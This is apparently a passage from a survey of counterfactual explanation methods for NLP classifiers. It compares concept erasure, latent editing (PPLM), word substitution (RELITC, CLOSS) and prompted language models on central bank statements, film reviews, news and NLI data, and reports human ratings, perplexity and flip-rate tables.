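Lemberger and Saillenfest's edit avoids this problem for linear classifiers, since x⊥ contains no copy that they can use. A nonlinear classifier may still find one. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), they tried to remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies so that even a nonlinear classifier could not recover it. Keeping only 150 dimensions reduced that classifier's accuracy from 99.4 to 55.9 per cent, close to chance, but also reduced accuracy on occupations from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. Changing a single direction is therefore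 minimal partly because it may leave much of the gender information in place.

### Vectors unlike any real text

An edit may also change a prediction for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common ways of editing or reconstructing a model's vectors, and all three produced vectors that differed measurably from natural ones.

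They illustrate the danger with a tiny network with three hidden units that sorts vectors into classes A and B. Natural A vectors activate the first or second unit, and no natural vector activates the third. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B vectors changes its label to A, but only because the edited vector activates the third unit. The edit therefore appears to work without showing how the network recognises natural A vectors.

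The edit could not activate unused units in Lemberger and Saillenfest's tests, because their classifiers add up weighted coordinates and have no hidden units. Their regression also helps by choosing a value of x∥ typical of real texts with a similar x⊥. The risk is greater for a classifier with several layers after the edit. Grant and colleagues reduced it by training the edit to stay close to the average of natural vectors with the desired properties. At moderate strength, this training did not make the edit less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that an edit may still activate unused units even when the deviations are smaller.

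Edits may be least reliable when no real text corresponds to the result. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared methods that switch a property with methods that remove it. They edited the subject's number (singular or plural) in BERT's vectors, then used separate probes to check whether this property had changed and another had not. AlterRep, which switches the property, had a combined score of 0.83 out of 1 in the last layer, while INLP, which uses the same linear classifiers to remove it, scored 0.46.

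Canby and colleagues suggest this is because "boy" has the plural "boys", while English has no version of the noun without number. The probes therefore had no real examples of what a vector without number should look like. This supports Lemberger and Saillenfest's decision to give the attribute a new value instead of erasing it. But it also weakens their argument for not decoding. That argument depends on texts with no plausible counterpart, such as the footballer's biography, and their tests against real counterfactuals could only include texts that have one.

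## How latent methods compare with word editing and prompted language models

Latent methods produce a counterfactual text by moving a vector and decoding it. Other methods replace words in the original or have a language model rewrite the whole text. Dobiczek and colleagues compared one latent method with two of these alternatives on statements from the US Federal Reserve, and asked central bank employees to judge the results.

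### Three ways to rewrite a central bank statement

The dataset contains 2,478 sentences from the speeches, meeting minutes and press conferences of the committee that sets US interest rates. About half are neutral. The rest are either "hawkish" (leaning towards tighter monetary policy) or "dovish" (leaning towards looser policy). The classifier, a large RoBERTa model, labels 71 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

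For each of the 494 test sentences, Dobiczek and colleagues picked a target label at random and generated five candidates with each method. They kept the candidate that the classifier assigned to the target label with the most confidence. If none got the target label, they picked one at random.

PPLM, the latent method, changes GPT-2's hidden states as GPT-2 generates text. The second method, Polyjuice, is GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of sentences, one an edited version of the other. It receives the original sentence, a code for the kind of change wanted (such as "negation"), and a copy of the sentence with blanks to fill. Given "Household spending [blank] projected to grow", it might fill the blank with "was not". Polyjuice receives no information about the classifier, and flipping labels is not its main purpose.

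The third method, RELITC, edits only the words that most influenced the classifier's label. It uses the classifier's gradients to estimate each token's influence and masks the tokens with the most. A BERT model trained on labelled statements then fills the gaps to suit the target label. It fills the gap with the highest-confidence prediction first, and updates its predictions for the remaining gaps after each choice. RELITC repeats this with different numbers of masks to find a small set that still flips the label.

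Dobiczek and colleagues report three attempts to make the dovish sentence "Market-based measures of inflation compensation remained low" hawkish. Inflation compensation is the extra return that investors demand to cover expected inflation. Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", which is what a reader would want. RELITC changed "compensation" to "unemployment", producing the meaningless phrase "inflation unemployment". PPLM left the sentence intact and added that consumer prices were up 0.1 per cent.

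### The lowest perplexity and the lowest ratings

Two groups rated the outputs from 1 to 5. Native English speakers from the UK and the US, recruited online, rated only fluency. They rated the outputs for 100 original sentences, and each output received five ratings, for a total of 1,500. Nine employees of three central banks rated both fluency and plausibility for the outputs from five of these sentences, again with five ratings per output. A plausible text had to resemble real statements, express the target stance and use its new words in a way that suited the domain.

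| Measure | PPLM | Polyjuice | RELITC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 37 | 91 | 101 |
| Edit distance from the original | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Target label reached (%) | 51 | 34 | 74 |
| Fluency, non-experts | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, experts | 2.26 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst ratings from both groups. The ranking of the three methods by perplexity was the reverse of their ranking by fluency.

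PPLM's low fluency score is well supported. In the larger survey, PPLM scored 0.54 below Polyjuice, more than four times the standard error implied by the published figures, and the difference between Polyjuice and RELITC was negligible. The plausibility scores are much less certain because they cover only five originals, and the gap between Polyjuice and RELITC is about one standard error. No method reached 3, which the survey labelled "sufficient".

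### Why perplexity misjudged the texts

Dobiczek and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, which PPLM also uses to generate text. This could have favoured PPLM, so they repeated the calculation with two other language models, one of them a GPT-2 fine-tuned on financial text. PPLM scored 36 and 44, while the other two methods scored between 104 and 112. PPLM's advantage therefore does not depend on generating and scoring text with exactly the same model, although all the scoring models were small and of a similar kind.

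A more likely reason is that PPLM writes by choosing words that a language model considers probable. Its texts were even more predictable than the real statements, with an average perplexity of 0.78 times that of the original. The ratios were 1.80 for Polyjuice and 1.67 for RELITC. A central bank's wording is full of unusual terms, so a method that keeps most of it also keeps its high perplexity. RELITC also puts spaces around hyphens, as in "Market - based", which may raise its perplexity without making the sentences harder to read.

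Across individual texts, perplexity had almost no correlation with the non-experts' fluency ratings (−0.06). Edit distance had a slightly stronger correlation (−0.21), so texts with fewer changes tended to get higher ratings, but it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Dobiczek and colleagues found no strong relationship among the outputs of any single method.

Perplexity may still contain information about fluency despite the correlation of −0.06. Polyjuice's perplexity scores had a standard deviation of 172, almost twice their mean, and a few extreme values can hide a relationship in this type of correlation. Combining the three methods can also hide a relationship, because a garbled PPLM text might have a higher perplexity than a good PPLM text but a lower one than a good RELITC text. Perplexity may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing outputs of the same method,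 but here it was misleading for ranking different methods.

### What the central bank employees objected to

The experts left 50 comments. More than half of those on Polyjuice were about changes that had little to do with the statement's stance. One output replaced a discussion of long-term unemployment with the number of members in each of three years. PPLM's main fault was unfinished sentences.

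PPLM and RELITC had trouble with specialist vocabulary. In the statement quoted earlier that called growth "still robust", RELITC changed "the expansion in economic activity" to "the impact of the response". The new sentence sounds like central bank prose, but the experts could not tell what it was meant to signal. Such errors help explain why RELITC scored higher than Polyjuice for fluency but lower for plausibility, since a method that avoids technical terms has fewer chances to misuse them.

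The two groups of raters gave fluency scores that differed by at most 0.22 points on the five originals they shared, so people without training in economics can probably judge whether such a sentence reads well. They would be less able to notice that "inflation unemployment" is not a real quantity.

### How far the result applies to other latent methods

PPLM had handicaps in this comparison that have little to do with moving vectors. It received only the opening of each original, which Dobiczek and colleagues describe as the first fifth of the text, up to ten words. The printed outputs repeat more than that, including one whole sentence of nine words. PPLM also stopped after 25 tokens, and the instructions to raters listed unfinished sentences as a fault in fluency. Letting it finish its sentences would probably have raised its score.

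The third handicap affects the share of labels flipped. The gradient that steered PPLM came from a separate small classifier trained on the same statements, not from the RoBERTa model being explained. RoBERTa influenced only the choice among the five finished candidates. RELITC, in contrast, used RoBERTa's gradients to decide which words to replace and tested its edits on RoBERTa as it went.

PPLM was only a stand-in for GYC, which might have stayed closer to the original texts. The results also come from a single dataset with an unusual vocabulary. They show that PPLM did worse than simple alternatives under these conditions, but not that latent methods in general do.

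### Prompted models against word substitution

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 question-and-passage pairs from QNLI, with a BERT classifier for each dataset. Two of the methods, HotFlip and the simpler version of CLOSS without latent optimisation, replace words. A third was Polyjuice.

The other two are forms of FIZLE, the method introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, which prompts a general language model without further training. The direct prompt asks for minimal changes to the text that would switch its label from one named label to another. The two-step prompt first asks which words led to the label, then asks the model to edit as few of them as possible. McAleese and Keane used GPT-4 Turbo for both.

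| Method | SST-2: labels flipped (%) | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: labels flipped (%) | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotFlip | 63 | 0.86 | 653 | 88 | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS, simpler version | 96 | 0.75 | 489 | 99 | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35 | 0.53 | 139 | 39 | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct prompt | 88 | 0.70 | 277 | 42 | 0.77 | 69 |
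| FIZLE, two-step prompt | 85 | 0.72 | 312 | 26 | 0.85 | 80 |

Similarity here is one minus the normalised edit distance. On film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo flipped most labels and did better than HotFlip, although HotFlip has access to the classifier's gradients. On QNLI, GPT-4 Turbo failed more than half the time, while CLOSS almost always succeeded.

McAleese and Keane suggest that on QNLI a method cannot always tell which words matter without access to the gradients. CLOSS exposed faults in a similar classifier, which appeared to rely on words shared by the question and the passage. This suggests a more specific reason. A language model asked to make a question unanswerable may change its meaning but keep the shared words. The new label would then be correct, but the classifier would not assign it.

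Such a failure could be useful evidence of a fault in the classifier if a person confirmed that the correct label had changed. But it would not explain the original decision, because the classifier's label stayed the same.

The evidence that prompted models wrote more natural text is weaker, because it consists only of perplexity scores from GPT-2. McAleese and Keane found that on SST-2, the language-model methods with lower perplexity changed more of the text, while the word-substitution methods with lower perplexity changed less. On film reviews, Polyjuice's output had the lowest perplexity and resembled the originals least. As with PPLM, some of the apparent gain in fluency may come from replacing unusual wording with more predictable wording.

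### Newer models and repeated attempts

Single prompts to newer models still often fail to flip the label of a separate classifier. *iFlip* tests the direct FIZLE prompt with three open models of different sizes and a BERT classifier, and compares it with a method that runs the classifier on each attempt and stops as soon as the label flips. After each failure, the language model receives feedback and writes a new version. In this comparison, the feedback combines the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words and the language model's own criticism of its text.

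| Texts | Model | Flipped, single prompt (%) | Flipped, with retries (%) | Similarity in meaning, single prompt | Similarity in meaning, with retries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | OLMo2-7B | 58.5 | 98.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3-32B | 68.4 | 97.0 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News topics | OLMo2-7B | 30.8 | 74.5 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
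| News topics | Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 97.5 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| News topics | LLaMA3.3-70B | 41.6 | 97.5 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SNLI hypotheses | OLMo2-7B | 40.4 | 77.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SNLI hypotheses | Qwen3-32B | 52.4 | 60.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| SNLI hypotheses | LLaMA3.3-70B | 53.4 | 60.2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With a single prompt, larger models did better on film reviews, but on news the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. A model that writes better is not necessarily better at predicting how another model will classify text. Sentiment is the easiest case because the words that make a review positive to a reader usually lead the classifier to label it positive too.

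An analysis of failed news edits found that the single-prompt methods often changed only some of the names that tied an article to its topic. Retrying largely solved this, but the results resembled the originals far less. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable when a sports story has to become a business story, but a rewrite with a similarity of 0.47 may differ in so many ways that a reader cannot tell which changes affected the label.

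Most of the gain seems to come from retrying and stopping at the first success. The classifier contributed mainly by accepting or rejecting finished texts. OLMo2-7B flipped 74 per cent of the news articles when it could retry without feedback, 80 per cent when it also received the most influential words according to SHAP, a common attribution method, and 79 per cent when it received random words instead. When it edited SNLI premises, it flipped 67 per cent with random words and 59 per cent with the influential ones.

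The result also depends on which model assigns the labels. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared several language models as judges of whether a counterfactual's label had changed. On 45 texts checked by people, the flip rate from even the best type of judge differed from the human rate by about 23 points on average. A developer explaining a particular classifier can avoid this problem by running that classifier on the counterfactual.

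### Models that explain their own predictions

A prompted model might be expected to do better when it explains its own label, because the same network writes the text and classifies it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, each model predicted whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model then had to change the description so that its prediction would flip.

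The descriptions were sentences generated from a few numbers, so the researchers could get a prediction for every possible combination of those numbers and find the nearest one with a different answer. This exhaustive search is impossible with ordinary text.

Without an instruction to keep the change small, o3 always reversed its own prediction but usually changed more than necessary. In 46 per cent of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. Such an answer reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of answers matched a smallest possible change. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the figure rose to 14.9 per cent, but validity fell, as described earlier.

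In a separate test, o3 always identified the nearest of four candidates, so poor arithmetic does not explain this. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model compared distances correctly but wrote as if another model were making the predictions, and none of the traces addressed what it would predict itself. Instructing it to address this raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

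Results on ordinary text are more favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families edited film reviews and SNLI texts to reverse their own labels. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the smallest models succeeded between 4 and 51 per cent of the time, and the largest between 87 and 94 per cent. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits also stayed fairly close to the originals, but how close they came to the smallest possible change is unknown.

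The finding that prompted models often fail to flip the label still holds when a model gets a single prompt and must change a separate classifier's output, at least outside film reviews. It no longer holds for large models that edit reviews to reverse labels the models themselves assigned, or, on reviews and news, for models that can test repeated attempts on the classifier. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all of these experiments. A stronger model might search more cleverly if it could query the classifier, but writing skill alone would not reveal which accidental patterns the classifier relies on.

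### Faithfulness and plausibility

Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o on 25 of the central bank statements. The prompt contained example sentences with the original label and with the target label, and allowed at most five changes. GPT-4o reached the target label in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for RELITC, 52 for PPLM and 36 for Polyjuice on the same texts. Each method again had up to five attempts per text. If the attempts were independent, a 35 per cent success rate per attempt would produce 88 per cent overall.

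The sample outputs read well. One hawkish statement ended with the committee's belief that "the risks remained weighted toward rising inflation", and GPT-4o made it neutral by writing that "the risks were balanced". But Dobiczek and colleagues doubt that such a generator would give useful explanations. It has no access to the classifier's workings, so its edits may reflect its own assumptions about hawkish language.

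This pair of sentences shows why the objection is serious. Suppose one classifier labels sentences by which way the risks lean, while another labels anything that mentions inflation as hawkish. Both could give the original and the rewrite the expected labels, because the rewrite both changes the balance of risks and removes the word "inflation". The explanation would therefore look equally convincing for a good classifier and a bad one. Changing "rising" to "falling" would distinguish them, because the second classifier would still call the sentence hawkish.

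A method that uses the classifier's gradients is more likely to find such a difference. It can identify a word that no sensible writer would think to change, such as "commentators" in the CLOSS example. On this view, an odd sentence is acceptable if it reveals something unexpected about the classifier.

One argument for plausible text is that the classifier's response is real no matter who wrote the sentence. If a fluent rewrite gets a different label, the classifier has treated two realistic inputs differently, and anyone can check this by running the classifier again. A response to "inflation unemployment", like a response to CLOSS's non-words, may show only how the classifier handles nonsense. Gradients do not remove this problem, because they estimate the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, whereas the edit replaces the whole word. RELITC also takes its replacement words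 from a separate BERT model, so even its edits come only partly from the classifier.

The central bank employees could not understand the phrase "the impact of the response". Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that a method needs to balance plausibility and faithfulness, because an implausible explanation may be useless in a specialist field even if it is faithful.

Existing scores do little to settle the dispute. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness score of the four methods, at 0.36 compared with 0.32 for RELITC, although it had no access to the classifier's workings. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this to the score's heavy dependence on whether the label flips. They also cite GPT-4o's poor result for distance from real statements with the target label as a reason to involve the classifier. But its distance was 32.4, compared with 31.6 to 32.2 for the other methods, which is a small difference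 given standard deviations of about 3 to 4.

Edits that agree more with human reasoning are not necessarily more faithful to the model either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* measured the share of each model's edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. Asking the model to list the important words before editing usually raised this share. For the largest LLaMA model on film reviews, it rose from 44 to 58 per cent, and the edits also reversed the model's own label more often. For the largest Qwen model, the share rose from 54 to 60 per cent, but the rate at which edits reversed the model's own label fell from 94 to 83 per cent.

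A more direct test is to undo the edits, as with CLOSS's substitutions, but in every combination. Five separate edits give only 32 versions, including the original and the full rewrite, so a program can run the classifier on all of them. Even when a fluent rewrite changes too much, the results can give evidence about which changed words affect the classifier, although some of the partial versions may be ungrammatical. However, undoing GPT-4o's edits can't show whether the classifier relies on a word that GPT-4o left alone.
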